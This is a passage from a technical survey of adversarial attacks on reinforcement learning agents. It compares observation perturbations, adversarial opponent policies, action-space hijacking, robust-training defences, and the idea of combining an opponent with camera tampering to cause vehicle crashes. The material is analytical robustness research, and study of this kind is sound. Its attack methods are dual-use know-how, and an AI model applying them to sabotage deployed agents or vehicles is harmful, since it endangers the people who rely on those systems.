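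Qiaoben and colleagues didn't compare the two on Atari, because they considered the learned policy too inefficient to train there. In Space Invaders, their two-stage attack cut the score of agents trained with the DQN algorithm from 509 to 0. The best other attack cut it to 80, and random noise cut it to 217. The deceptive policy added almost nothing against agents trained with PPO, whose score was 166 under the two-stage attack and 172 under the best other attack.

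Choosing a good action also helps little if the perturbation method can't make the agent take it. In the shooting game BeamRider, an attack that followed the deceptive policy reduced the DQN agent's score to 7 with a ten-step gradient search, but left it at 308 with a single step. A simpler attack, which uses the victim's value estimates to choose a bad action, reduced the score to 134 with one step. Black-box attackers usually have weaker perturbation methods, especially when they need one particular outcome, so they may gain less from a deceptive policy. Their task is still easier than forcing a particular one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, since most games have only a few possible actions.

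Qiaoben and colleagues also proved a limit on the victim's return under attack:

return under attack ≤ R(π⁻) + α̂ + C·β₁/(1 − γ) + 2γC·√(β₀/2)/(1 − γ)²

R(π⁻) is the worst possible return, and α̂ is how far the attacker's policy falls short of it. β₀ and β₁ measure how imperfectly the victim copies that policy, and C depends on how much a single action can affect the return. If γ is 0.99 and β₀ is 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times C. The theorem therefore guarantees heavy damage only when the victim copies the deceptive policy almost perfectly.

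### A director and an actor

PA-AD, which Yanchao Sun and colleagues published in 2022, also splits the attack into two parts. A trained policy called the director chooses how to shift the victim's action probabilities. An optimisation step called the actor, which normally needs the victim's gradients, then finds the perturbation that shifts them furthest in that direction. In Pong, which has six possible actions, the director outputs six numbers instead of thousands. The director also trains on the victim's responses to perturbations, so it can learn which shifts are achievable, unlike a deceptive policy, which trains without the victim.

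Later tests by other groups have been less favourable to PA-AD. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that combines past frames into an internal state and acts on that state. They gave every attacker the victim's gradients and let it change each pixel value by up to 24/255. The table shows how much each attack reduced the return. The fixed perturbation is Tekgul and Marchal's method, which adds the same pattern to every frame.

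| Attack | Walking robot | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 2% | 67% |
| Fixed perturbation | 23% | 14% |
| PA-AD | 17% | 19% |
| CIVA | 26% | 86% |

PA-AD's director didn't make it consistently stronger than attacks with no trained policy. The evidence is limited because there were only five episodes per attack. All the Pong scores are whole numbers, which is unlikely for averages of five games unless the researchers rounded them.

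CIVA works without a learned attack policy. It first records 600 perturbations that lower the victim's own estimate of its future reward, then extracts the 32 directions that best describe them. At each step, the attacker adjusts only 32 numbers, one for each direction, instead of 12,288 pixel values. The attack reduced the walking robot's return by only 7% when it used 32 random directions, and by 13% when it searched over all pixels, so much of the gain came from searching in good directions. A score-based attacker could measure the slopes along 32 directions in 64 queries, but Wang and colleagues used the victim's gradients to find theirs. A black-box attacker would have to find them some other way, perhaps on a substitute agent.

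### Learned perturbations without the victim's gradients

The most direct black-box test comes from He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. Their attack, AAT, uses a transformer that chooses each perturbation from the episode's earlier states, actions and perturbations. It trains on recorded attacks and favours perturbations with a high advantage A, which means that they did more damage than was typical in that state. Estimates of A can be far too high in unfamiliar states, so He and colleagues compress them:

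Ã = A / (1 + λ|A|)

If λ is 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, 10 becomes 0.91, and 100 becomes 0.99, so a large overestimate can't dominate the choice.

In the black-box tests, every attacker transferred perturbations from a substitute agent without using the victim's gradients. Each column of the table shows the average Breakout scores of a victim trained with a different algorithm. AdvRL-GAN uses reinforcement learning to train a network that generates perturbed frames.

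| Attack | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 385 | 413 | 427 |
| Fast gradient sign | 118 | 120 | 128 | 130 |
| Timed attack | 68 | 68 | 70 | 69 |
| PA-AD | 98 | 124 | 114 | 100 |
| AdvRL-GAN | 41 | 45 | 47 | 48 |
| AAT | 28 | 20 | 22 | 20 |

The best learned attacks did much more damage than the transferred fast gradient sign method. But PA-AD was hardly better than that method against three of the four victims, and it lost every time to the timed attack, which involves no learning. The attacks also differ in how they compute perturbations, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from a learned policy. The table also doesn't include random noise.

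He et al. report that AAT's overall advantage over the existing reward-based attack is about 3% across white-box and black-box tests. In the black-box Breakout tests, the victim scores 30% to 58% lower under AAT than under AdvRL-GAN, a gap equal to 3% to 7% of its normal score. The practical difference is small because both attacks remove almost nine tenths of the normal score or more.

AAT needs good attacks to learn from. In Seaquest, the DQN victim normally scored 2,385. AAT reduced this to 360 after training on recordings in which the fast gradient sign method had removed more than 80% of the victim's return, but only to 2,326 after training on recordings of random perturbations. So the policy improves on an existing gradient attack but doesn't replace it. Once trained, it produces a perturbation in about 2 ms, fast enough for a game running at 60 frames per second.

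He and colleagues also attacked a five-member StarCraft team by perturbing one member's observations. AAT reduced the team's reward and win rate more than PA-AD and AdvRL-GAN did. Corrupting one member's observations can therefore harm the whole team, as in Jieyu Lin's work.

### Changing actions instead of observations

An attacker who controls the victim's actuators doesn't have to fool its network and needs no gradients from the victim or a substitute. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained such an attacker against simulated robots that drive to a goal. The attacker's policy changes each movement command to try to steer the robot to a different place. At each step, the policy is rewarded for the distance the robot gains towards that place and penalised if the robot reaches its original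 goal. Training the attacker requires the environment and either a working copy of the victim or a close substitute.

The victim still sees its true position, so it tends to correct its course at the next step, but the attack still worked. On average, a simple robot reached the attacker's goal 11.1 times per 1,000-step episode and its own goal only 0.8 times. A car with more complicated movement reached the attacker's goal 5.5 times and its own 4.7 times. Random disturbances would be unlikely to bring a robot to one particular place this often, so the attacker's policy must have learned to steer the victim.

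These attackers received only the victim's actions and the distance to the attacker's goal. Attackers that also received the victim's sensor readings did worse, reaching their goal 6.2 times with the simple robot and 1.5 times with the car. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra information acted as noise during training. A better-trained attacker could have ignored it, so the result reflects unreliable training and doesn't show that sensor readings are useless to an attacker.

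Victims that often used the largest possible commands, such as full speed forwards or backwards, were harder to steer. One likely reason is that the attacker can't push a command beyond its maximum. But Lee and colleagues warn that constantly switching between extremes would wear out real machinery sooner.

### What robust training does to these attacks

Robust training can stop an attack that treats each step separately but still leave the victim vulnerable to a learned attack. He and colleagues attacked Pong agents trained with one of two defences. Some had adversarial training, and others were penalised for changing their decisions under small perturbations, a method based on the state-adversarial process. The table shows the range of returns across four victims for each defence.

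| Attack | Adversarial training | Penalty for changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 to 21.0 | 18.9 to 20.2 |
| Fast gradient sign | 16.1 to 19.2 | 17.4 to 20.0 |
| Timed attack | 15.1 to 20.1 | 17.2 to 18.2 |
| PA-AD | −7.4 to −4.6 | −8.1 to 1.3 |
| AAT | −12.1 to −8.0 | −9.5 to −1.5 |

The defended victims won easily against the simpler attacks but usually lost to PA-AD and AAT. A learned policy therefore helps an attacker much more against these defended agents than against undefended ones, whose scores simple gradient attacks already reduce drastically. These tests don't separate white-box from black-box attacks, so we can't tell from them whether a learned policy keeps this advantage when the attacker lacks the victim's gradients.

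Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) in 2021. The developer trains a perturbation policy against the current agent, then trains the agent to do well under that policy's perturbations, and repeats both steps. The agent therefore trains against attacks that plan ahead. But ATLA's effectiveness is limited by the strength of the attacker it trains, and such attackers are hard to train on images.

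WocaR, published in 2022 by Yongyuan Liang and colleagues, does without a trained attacker. It estimates how badly things could go if an attacker chose among all the actions that a permitted perturbation could cause:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · min Q(s′, a′), over the actions a′ that an attacker could cause in s′

If a perturbation in the next state could lead the agent to take an action worth either 9 or 4, the worst-case estimate uses 4. Training then raises this estimate along with the ordinary return. The developer has to work out which actions a perturbation could cause, but can use the agent's weights to do so.

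Lee and colleagues tried three ways of training robots against their action attack. Training the robot and the attacker together from the start, roughly as in ATLA, didn't help, and neither did training a new robot against a finished attacker. Fine-tuning an already trained robot did help, cutting the number of times it reached the attacker's goal from 10.8 to 6.0 per episode and raising the number of times it reached its own goal from one to 5.7. Without an attack, however, the fine-tuned robot reached its own goal 9.4 times instead of 11.5.

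### Learning how to search against classifiers

Reinforcement learning can also improve attacks on classifiers, where there is no future reward to plan for. The policy learns which changes are worth trying. *Policy-Driven Attack* (Ziang Yan et al., 2021) used a trained policy to propose search directions for a decision-based attack.

In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to carry out a score-based attack. The policy's inputs are the current picture, its correct label and the victim's scores. At each step it picks five pixel values and changes each by up to 0.05. The attacker then queries the victim once and keeps the change only if the victim's confidence in the correct label falls. The policy learns from many pictures, while competing attacks start from scratch on each one.

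This is close to random search with a trained proposal rule, so the Square Attack is a natural comparison. The table gives success rates and average queries per successful attack on images the policy hadn't seen in training, with an L2 limit of 0.3. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 53%, 335 | 61%, 350 | 31%, 344 |
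| CIFAR-10, learned search | 59%, 315 | 64%, 259 | 28%, 332 |
| SVHN, Square Attack | 48%, 263 | 48%, 273 | 29%, 262 |
| SVHN, learned search | 45%, 285 | 60%, 255 | 32%, 344 |

The learned search succeeded more often in four of the six cases, and its average advantage was three percentage points. Domico and colleagues emphasise a larger gain on VGG-16 and SVHN, 17 points with 31% fewer queries. That version had no fixed limit on perturbation size, and its perturbations averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the Square Attack. With the same limit for both attacks, the gain on VGG-16 and SVHN was 12 points, with about 7% fewer queries.

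These averages also leave out the queries made during training. The policy went through 1,200 updates, so training took about 2.5 million queries if each update used 2,048, the default in the software Domico and colleagues chose. Even on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, where the learned search saved the most queries, an attacker would need about 27,000 successful attacks to save as many as training used. Training on a substitute model would avoid most of these queries to the victim, but the policy would then have to work on a model it had never attacked.

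## Does more information about the victim make an adversarial policy stronger?

An adversarial policy usually learns only from its own observations and whether it won. Several groups have tried to strengthen it with ideas from black-box attacks, such as training a substitute model of the victim. These methods change only how the adversary is trained; it still acts as an ordinary player and can't alter the victim's inputs.

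### Training with a copy of the victim

PPO, the algorithm behind the original humanoid attacks, trains an agent to win more often but isn't designed to look for an opponent's weaknesses. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives the adversary a second goal of changing what the victim does next. The attacker can see the victim's observations and actions but has no access to its network.

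Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary plays a batch of games, and the attacker records what the victim observed and did.
2. The attacker trains two networks on these recordings. The first, F, copies the victim by predicting its action from its observation. The second, H, predicts the victim's next observation from its current one and both players' actions.
3. The attacker uses F to estimate how much attention the victim is paying to the adversary at each step, and converts this into a weight λ between 0 and 1.
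4. The attacker updates the adversary with PPO to win more often and, with weight λ, to change the victim's next action.

The added training term is

L_ad = ‖â − a‖₁ − ‖ô − o‖₁

Here a and o are the victim's next action and observation in the recorded game, and â and ô are the two networks' predictions of them if the adversary moves differently. The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute changes.

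Suppose a slight arm movement would change the victim's observation by 0.1 and its action by 0.5. The term is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A lunge that changes the observation by 0.9 and the action by 0.7 scores −0.2, so training favours the arm movement. As with an adversarial example, the attacker wants a small change in input to cause a large change in output. But the adversary has to change the victim's observation by moving its own body, and large changes to the observation are penalised rather than ruled out by a fixed limit.

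To find λ, the attacker first uses F's gradient to measure how much each number in the observation affects the victim's action. The attacker then makes a reduced observation, which keeps only the numbers that describe the adversary, multiplied by their importance, and sets the rest to zero. If I is the largest difference between F's outputs for the full and reduced observations, then

λ = 1 / (1 + I)

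If the outputs are almost the same, information about the adversary is enough to explain the victim's choice, and λ is close to 1. If they differ by 3, λ is 0.25.

L_ad could reward the adversary for changing the victim's actions without making them worse. The reward for winning has to correct for this.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on You Shall Not Pass and a version of Pong in which two trained agents control the paddles. They trained each kind of adversary from eight random starting points. The table shows average win rates and how many training steps the adversary took to win half its games.

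| Game | Original attack | With the added term | Steps to 50%, original | Steps to 50%, added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | about 50% | about 60% | 20 million | 11 million |
| Pong | 90% | 100% | 1.3 million | 1.0 million |

In You Shall Not Pass, the original attack levelled off just above a 50% win rate. The 11 million steps therefore partly reflect the new attack's higher final win rate, and are weak evidence that it learns faster. Pong is a better test of speed because both attacks went well past 50%, and there the new attack needed about a quarter fewer steps.

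The weight λ was essential. With a constant λ, the adversary won about 50% of games in You Shall Not Pass, no more than with the original attack. With random importance values, it won only about 40%. The distance measure also mattered. The L2 norm worked well in Pong, where the victim observes only 13 numbers, but it made the attack weaker than the original in You Shall Not Pass, where the victim observes 380. A badly chosen training term can therefore make the attack weaker than it would be without a substitute.

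### Would the victim's real network help more?

Wu and colleagues also replaced F, their copy of the victim's network, with the real network, and the win rates stayed about the same in both games. Errors in the copy therefore don't seem to limit this attack. But the attack uses the network only to calculate an extra training term, so the result doesn't show that white-box access is useless in general.

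Casper and colleagues used white-box access differently, by including the victim's internal activations in their adversary's observation at every step. This sped up the adversary's training and made the final adversary stronger. Activations can reveal what the victim is about to do, which lets the adversary respond during the game.

Their result suggests how much an attacker could gain from more information, but the attacker must keep reading the victim's activations during the attack. An attacker using the method of Wu and colleagues needs the substitute only during training.

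### Lowering the victim's reward

An adversary can also learn from the victim's rewards. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, point out that many games aren't strictly zero-sum. Both players may lose points for a draw, or earn points along the way for things like collecting resources. An adversary that maximises its own reward can then do well without hurting the victim. They instead trained it to maximise

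J = V_adversary − V_victim

where V is a player's expected future reward. The attacker needs to know the victim's reward at each step, but not its observations or network.

Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss is worth −1, and a draw gives both players −1. An adversary that can't win gets −1 whether it loses or draws, so training it on its own reward favors neither outcome. The new adversary is trained on J, its own expected reward minus the victim's. J is −2 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so this training favors a draw. In a strictly zero-sum game, V_victim equals −V_adversary, so J is just twice the adversary's own expected reward. Guo and colleagues accept that their method should offer no advantage there.

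They also proved that J never falls from one update to the next if training penalises the largest change in the adversary's policy at any state. Their working algorithm uses PPO's clipping instead, which limits policy changes only approximately, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it.

The table gives the adversary's win rate in five games, calculated from how often the victim avoided losing.

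| Game | Original attack | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 55% | 86% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% | 74% |
| Sumo Humans | 35% | 47% |
| Sumo Ants | 9% | 14% |
| StarCraft II | 36% | 98% |

The StarCraft II result is the most striking. It fits the explanation because a player can collect resources without affecting its opponent. But the victim was probably not fully trained. When Guo and colleagues retrained it on a mixture of games against the adversary and an ordinary opponent, its win rate against the ordinary opponent rose from 46% to 83%.

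They also blinded the victims to the adversary, as Gleave and colleagues had done. In You Shall Not Pass this raised the victim's rate of wins and ties from 26% to 98%, so the adversary had been winning by affecting what the victim observed. In StarCraft II the rate rose only from 2% to 24%, even though a blinded victim could still play well enough to win or tie 98% of games against the original attack. The new adversary therefore probably won mostly by playing well and only partly by confusing its opponent.

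In Sumo Ants, the new adversary learned to avoid losing by jumping to the ground before touching the victim, which counts as a draw. It won or drew about 88% of episodes. Blinding the victim made almost no difference, so the adversary was exploiting the game's rules. The strategy would have been useless under the stricter rule that Gleave and colleagues used in Sumo Humans.

The new, stronger StarCraft adversary was also more useful for defence. A victim retrained against the original adversary won or drew only 4% of its games against the new one. A victim retrained against the new adversary won or drew 89% of its games against that adversary and 99% against the original.

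### Rewarding exploration

An adversary can fail because it never tries a strategy that works. PPO explores by randomly varying the adversary's actions, which is inefficient when the only reward comes at the end of a game. One remedy is a curiosity bonus, which rewards the adversary for reaching unfamiliar situations.

Gong and colleagues (2022) combined curiosity with information about the victim. According to *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), this attack won 76% of episodes in You Shall Not Pass but needed the victim's value function, the network that estimates its future reward. Developers use that network to train the agent, but the deployed agent doesn't need it, so an attacker is unlikely to have access to it.

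The attack that Zheng and colleagues designed, IMAP, needs neither the value function nor a substitute model. The attacker sees the states of both players and whether the victim succeeded, and maximises

J_IMAP = J_success + τ · J_explore

J_success rises as the victim fails more often, and τ sets the size of the exploration bonus. They tried four bonuses:

- State coverage rewards the adversary for visiting states as evenly as possible.
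- Policy coverage rewards it for reaching states that earlier versions of the adversary rarely reached.
- The risk bonus rewards it for drawing the victim towards a chosen state, normally the one where the victim started.
- The divergence bonus rewards it for behaving differently from its earlier versions.

For the first two, the attacker estimates how familiar a state is from its distance to recorded states. Suppose each state is a single number and the recorded states are 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 4.0. A new state at 1.2 is 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, and one at 3.0 is 1.0 from its nearest neighbour. If the attacker uses one neighbour and calculates density as one divided by distance, the densities are 10 and 1. The adversary receives a larger bonus for the second state because it is less familiar.

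A large bonus could distract the adversary from winning, so IMAP can adjust τ automatically:

τ = 1 / (1 + λ), where λ rises when J_success falls

This λ, which is unrelated to the attention weight in the substitute attack, starts at zero, so τ starts at 1. If J_success drops by 0.2 and the adjustment rate is 5, λ rises to 1 and the exploration bonus is halved.

With the policy-coverage bonus and this adjustment, the adversary's win rate rose from 59.64% to 83.91% in You Shall Not Pass, and from 47.02% to 56.96% in Kick and Defend. In You Shall Not Pass, the IMAP adversary learned to intercept the runner instead of collapsing on the ground. A good blocker would do this anyway, so some of the gain may come from generally better play. A test with a blinded runner could show how much of the gain depends on confusing the runner.

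Information about the victim still seems to matter in IMAP. In two-player games, the bonus is a weighted sum of coverage of the adversary's states and coverage of the victim's. When Zheng and colleagues gave the victim's part zero weight, the win rate fell to about 60%, the same as with no bonus. The attack worked well with equal weights and with zero weight on the adversary's part. So the useful signal seems to be whether the victim is reaching new states, which an attacker can see without access to the victim's network.

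### Exploration in perturbation attacks

Zheng and colleagues also added the bonuses to a perturbation policy that changes a single agent's observations. They compared it with SA-RL, the learned perturbation policy of Huan Zhang and colleagues, which had the same perturbation budget and reward but no bonus. The next table gives average returns over 300 episodes for victims trained with WocaR, the defence based on worst-case estimates of future reward.

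| Task | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | IMAP, policy coverage | Best of the four bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,633 | 1,850 | 1,646 | 1,646 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 4,244 | 2,871 | 2,874 | 2,740 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 5,969 | 4,257 | 4,026 | 3,734 |

The best exploration bonus reduced the victims' returns by 54%, 34% and 38%. SA-RL had already reduced them by 49%, 31% and 29%, so the bonus added only 3 to 9 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives losses of 34% to 54% on four tasks, but its results include WocaR agents for only these three.

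Choosing the best of four attacks after seeing the results also favours IMAP. The policy-coverage bonus on its own was no better than SA-RL in Walker2d. The best bonus beat SA-RL there by only 131 points, and episode scores had standard deviations of more than 1,100, so chance could easily explain the gap.

Exploration helped much more in tasks where the attacker's only feedback was whether the victim reached its goal. In one walking task, SA-RL lowered the victim's score only from 0.95 to 0.85 with 5 million samples, while the risk bonus lowered it to −0.04 with half a million. But the risk bonus had no effect in the corresponding HalfCheetah task, and across all nine such tasks it did worse on average than SA-RL. Policy coverage had the best average of the four, with a victim score of 0.28, compared with 0.40 under SA-RL.

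### Letting a language model write the reward

In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to design the adversary's reward. In their attack, ARCS, GPT-4o receives a description of the game and writes four reward functions. The attacker briefly trains an adversary with each one and records its progress. GPT-4o then picks the most successful reward and writes four more based on that result. The process took four rounds and 32 calls to the language model.

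In Sumo Humans, the final reward gives the adversary points for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing its opponent. It puts more weight on stability early in training and more on aggression as the win rate improves. These are sensible goals against any sumo opponent. Jiang and colleagues say the rewards target the particular victim's weaknesses, but didn't compare them with an equally detailed reward written without feedback from games against that victim.

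ARCS then looks for critical states, where a mistake by the victim does the most harm. The attacker trains a selector to choose a limited number of steps where replacing the victim's action with a random one lowers the victim's return the most. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim failed in 52% of episodes without replacements, 57% with replacements at random steps and 79% with replacements at the chosen steps. This method finds important moments more directly than the action probabilities that Lin and colleagues used.

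Finally, the attacker continues training the adversary with an extra reward at those states. Like the added term in the substitute attack, this reward is higher when a small change in the victim's observation causes a large change in its action. The table gives success rates before and after this stage for adversaries first trained with one of three rewards.

| Environment | Win or loss only | Reward difference | Language model's reward |
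|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% → 43% | 51% → 59% | 60% → 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% → 57% | 74% → 79% | 80% → 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% → 75% | 80% → 86% | 87% → 91% |
| Merging onto a motorway | 33% → 37% | 38% → 44% | 53% → 60% |
| Leaving a motorway | 28% → 33% | 41% → 45% | 51% → 55% |
| Car cutting in from a slip road | 27% → 31% | 33% → 38% | 51% → 54% |

The last stage raised every success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. It also gave the adversaries extra training, so a fair comparison would give them the same extra training without the critical states. The language model's reward had a larger effect, adding 19 to 29 points to the original attack's success rates. Jiang and colleagues report one success rate for each case with no margin of error, which makes the smaller gains especially hard to judge.

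The ARCS paper describes its method as a black-box attack in which the attacker can't change the victim's actions. This restriction holds when the finished adversary plays, but the search for critical states repeatedly overrides the victim's actions and measures the victim's return. In practice, the attacker would need a working copy of the victim to experiment on.

### Are the gains larger than the luck of training?

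You Shall Not Pass is the only game that all these attacks were tested on. The table shows how often the adversary won and what the attacker needed besides playing the game and finding out who won. The original attack's results differ because each group reran it for comparison.

| New attack | Extra information or control | Original attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute and attention | Victim's observations and actions | about 50% | about 60% |
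| Reward difference | Victim's reward at each step | 52% | 74% |
| Curiosity | Victim's value function | not compared here | 76% |
| IMAP | States of both players | 60% | 84% |
| ARCS | Victim's observations, actions and return, and control of a copy | 51% | 85% |

The table isn't a reliable ranking of the new attacks, because the researchers used different training runs and sometimes different victims or rules. The original attack's result in Kick and Defend was 47% in the IMAP tests, 55% in the reward-difference tests and 68% in the ARCS tests, so a gap of 10 points between two papers could easily come from the set-up.

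None of the new attacks beat the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for the original attack in You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five adversaries, while Wu and colleagues averaged over eight starting points. Wu and colleagues think the starting points explain why their version of the original attack did so much worse. If so, luck in training can matter more than their new term, which added 10 points.

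Even eight starting points may be too few to confirm a small gain. If win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, the difference between two eight-run averages would have a standard error of 7.5 points. A 10-point gain would then be weak evidence of an improvement, but the 62-point gain in StarCraft II would be far too large to explain by chance.

The case that extra information makes an attack's results more stable is somewhat stronger. Wu et al. and Guo et al. found that their adversaries' results varied less between training runs than those of the original attack. This helps an attacker who can train only once, but an attacker who can train several times can repeat the original attack and keep the best adversary. To show that extra information makes the strongest adversary stronger, researchers would have to give both attacks the same number of runs and compare the best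 adversary from each in new games.

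## What happens when an opponent's actions and input perturbations are combined?

In a joint attack, a single attacker controls an opponent and also perturbs what the victim observes. For example, suppose an attacker drives one car and can tamper with the camera of another. If the attacker only pulls out of a side road, the victim can see the car and brake. Erasing cars from the camera image is also harmless when there is no car to erase. But pulling out while erasing the attacker's car from the image can cause a crash.

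Nobody seems to have measured how much input perturbations add to an adversarial policy. A limited literature search found no experiment in which one attacker both controlled an opponent and perturbed the inputs of a trained reinforcement learning agent. The search didn't specifically cover learned driving policies or cyber defence, so such an experiment may exist there.

### Why the best joint attack can't be weaker than its parts

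At each step, the joint attacker chooses the opponent's action a and an observation s̄ from the permitted set B(s). The victim reacts to s̄, but the environment moves on from the true state s:

T_joint(s′ | s, a, s̄) = Σ_b π_v(b | s̄) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Because the victim is fixed, this is again a one-player problem. Each of the attacker's actions is now a pair (a, s̄).

Let J(α, g) be the victim's expected return when the opponent follows policy α and rule g picks the observations. Let α₀ be an ordinary opponent and g₀ the rule that changes nothing. Then

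min J(α, g) over all α and g ≤ the smaller of min J(α, g₀) over α and min J(α₀, g) over g

Joint attacks include an opponent acting alone (using g₀) and a perturbation alone (using α₀), so the best joint attack does at least as much damage as either.

The argument assumes that the joint attacker may leave the observations alone, may play like an ordinary opponent, and has the same perturbation budget as before. It compares only the best possible attacks and doesn't establish how large the difference is, which is zero if an opponent can already win every game.

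### An opponent that the attacker only partly controls

The nearest formal work covers the opponent's side of the problem. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, studied an attacker who has hijacked another agent but doesn't fully control it. (They are not the group behind DPAttack.) The hijacked agent follows

π_α = (1 − ε) · π̂_α + ε · π̃_α

where π̂_α is its normal policy and π̃_α is the attacker's. With ε = 0.2, the attacker chooses the action at one step in five on average. With ε = 1, this is the ordinary adversarial policy of Gleave and colleagues.

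The victim's observations stay accurate throughout, so this isn't a joint attack. But ε limits the opponent much as a norm limits a perturbation. A joint attack would have separate limits for the opponent's actions and the input perturbations, and researchers could lower one and measure how much they must raise the other to do the same damage.

Liu and colleagues proved that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, partial control changes the victim's expected return by at most 2ε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the fraction of steps the attacker controls and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the return can never exceed 100, and the bound reaches 100 at ε = 0.005. The bound therefore doesn't limit the damage from an attacker who controls more than one step in 200.

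Their experiments used RoboSumo, a wrestling contest between simulated robots. They compared a fully controlled opponent with a partly controlled one, at ε = 0.2, that won equally often, and found that the partly controlled opponent kept the victim's observations much closer to normal. A joint attack might similarly let the opponent behave less strangely, even if it won no more games.

They also proposed a defence in which the attacker and the victim train together, with the attacker learning much faster, so that the victim always trains against something close to its worst opponent. They proved that this leads to the most robust victim on average over training, but only for policies stored as tables of probabilities. In RoboSumo, where the policies are neural networks, it produced less exploitable victims than self-play did. Neither the proof nor the experiments cover perturbed observations.

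### The closest experiments

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) gives one attacker control of both the opponents' actions and the victim's inputs, but the victim is a rule-based driver. A simulated car approaches a crosswalk at up to 11 metres per second and brakes for the nearest pedestrian in the road. At every step, the attacker sets each pedestrian's acceleration (two numbers) and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed (four numbers).

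The attacker aimed to find the most likely collision. It received a small penalty at each step for improbable movements or errors, and a very large one if the episode ended without a collision. Two search methods, reinforcement learning and tree search, both found collisions in all three test scenarios. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning hardly used the sensor errors, because moving the pedestrians incurred smaller penalties.

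The kind of collision found depends heavily on the reward. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the original reward mostly produced collisions that weren't the car's fault, such as a pedestrian walking into its side. They then rewarded only collisions in which the car broke a set of safety rules. In one of the resulting crashes, a pedestrian stepped out and the car failed to stop because of the sensor errors, much like the side-road example.

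Another experiment, with two cars and two pedestrians, added a bonus for variety to the reward. Under the original reward, all 25 failures the search returned came from a pedestrian approaching a car. With the bonus, there were 15 of these, 4 in which a car came too close to a pedestrian, and 6 in which one car came too close to the other.

Neither group ran the attack with only the pedestrians or only the sensor errors, so their results can't show whether the combination did more damage than its parts.

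Work on trained agents has studied opponents' actions and input perturbations separately. Zheng and colleagues tested their exploration bonuses on each type of attack, but never on the two combined. In *SUB-PLAY* (2024), the attacker controls a whole opposing team but may not manipulate the environment. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), the attacker picks one member of a team and perturbs its observations, with no opponent involved.

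Other researchers have combined perturbed observations with perturbed actions. The PA-AD paper, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), suggested this as future work, with one director guiding a separate actor for each. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines such an attacker and treats it as part of the environment, so a team can train against it with standard algorithms. In both cases, the attacker tampers with the victims' own observations and actions instead of playing against them.

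### Why a trained joint attack may fall short

The formal argument is about the best possible attack, and training may not find it.

One reason is that the attacker has more to learn. The runner in You Shall Not Pass observes 380 numbers, so a policy that perturbs all of them needs 380 outputs in addition to those that move the blocker. Most random changes to these outputs do nothing useful, which makes it harder to tell which movements helped. The attacker could simplify learning by having the policy choose a target action for the victim instead of all 380 perturbations, and using a separate search to find the perturbation, as in two-stage attacks.

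The crosswalk experiment shows that even leaving a channel unused can be difficult. The table gives each method's best collision score. Scores closer to zero mean a more likely collision. The middle column is the tree search's score with the penalty for sensor errors removed.

| Scenario | Tree search | Tree search, errors not counted | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the lane's centre | −131 | −71 | −62 |
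| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Between a third and three fifths of the tree search's penalty came from small sensor errors that it never set to zero, probably because it sets the errors only indirectly, by choosing seeds for a random number generator that almost never produces exact zeros. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning did not have this problem.

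A safer approach is to start with a trained adversarial policy and all perturbations set to zero, then continue training both the opponent's actions and the perturbations. If the attacker keeps the original policy whenever the new one does worse, the joint attack is at least about as strong as the opponent alone.

A second problem arises if the attacker trains the opponent against an unperturbed victim and adds the perturbations later, because the opponent may depend on the victim seeing it correctly. When Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent, the normal blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%, while the adversary's fell from 86% to 1%. Blinding is much cruder than a small perturbation, but the result shows that two attacks that each harm the runner can make it almost unbeatable when combined.

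The opponent's actions and the input perturbations may also exploit the same weakness. The adversary in You Shall Not Pass wins by producing observations that confuse the runner, and a perturbation changes those same observations. Once the runner has fallen over, confusing it further achieves nothing. They should combine better when the opponent does physical harm, like the car in the side road, and the perturbation hides it.

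### A two-by-two test

To find out whether the channels help each other, researchers need to measure the attacker's win rate W in four conditions: with neither channel, with the trained opponent only, with the perturbation only, and with both. In the conditions without a trained opponent, the victim plays an ordinary one. The interaction is

I = W_both − W_opponent − W_perturbation + W_neither

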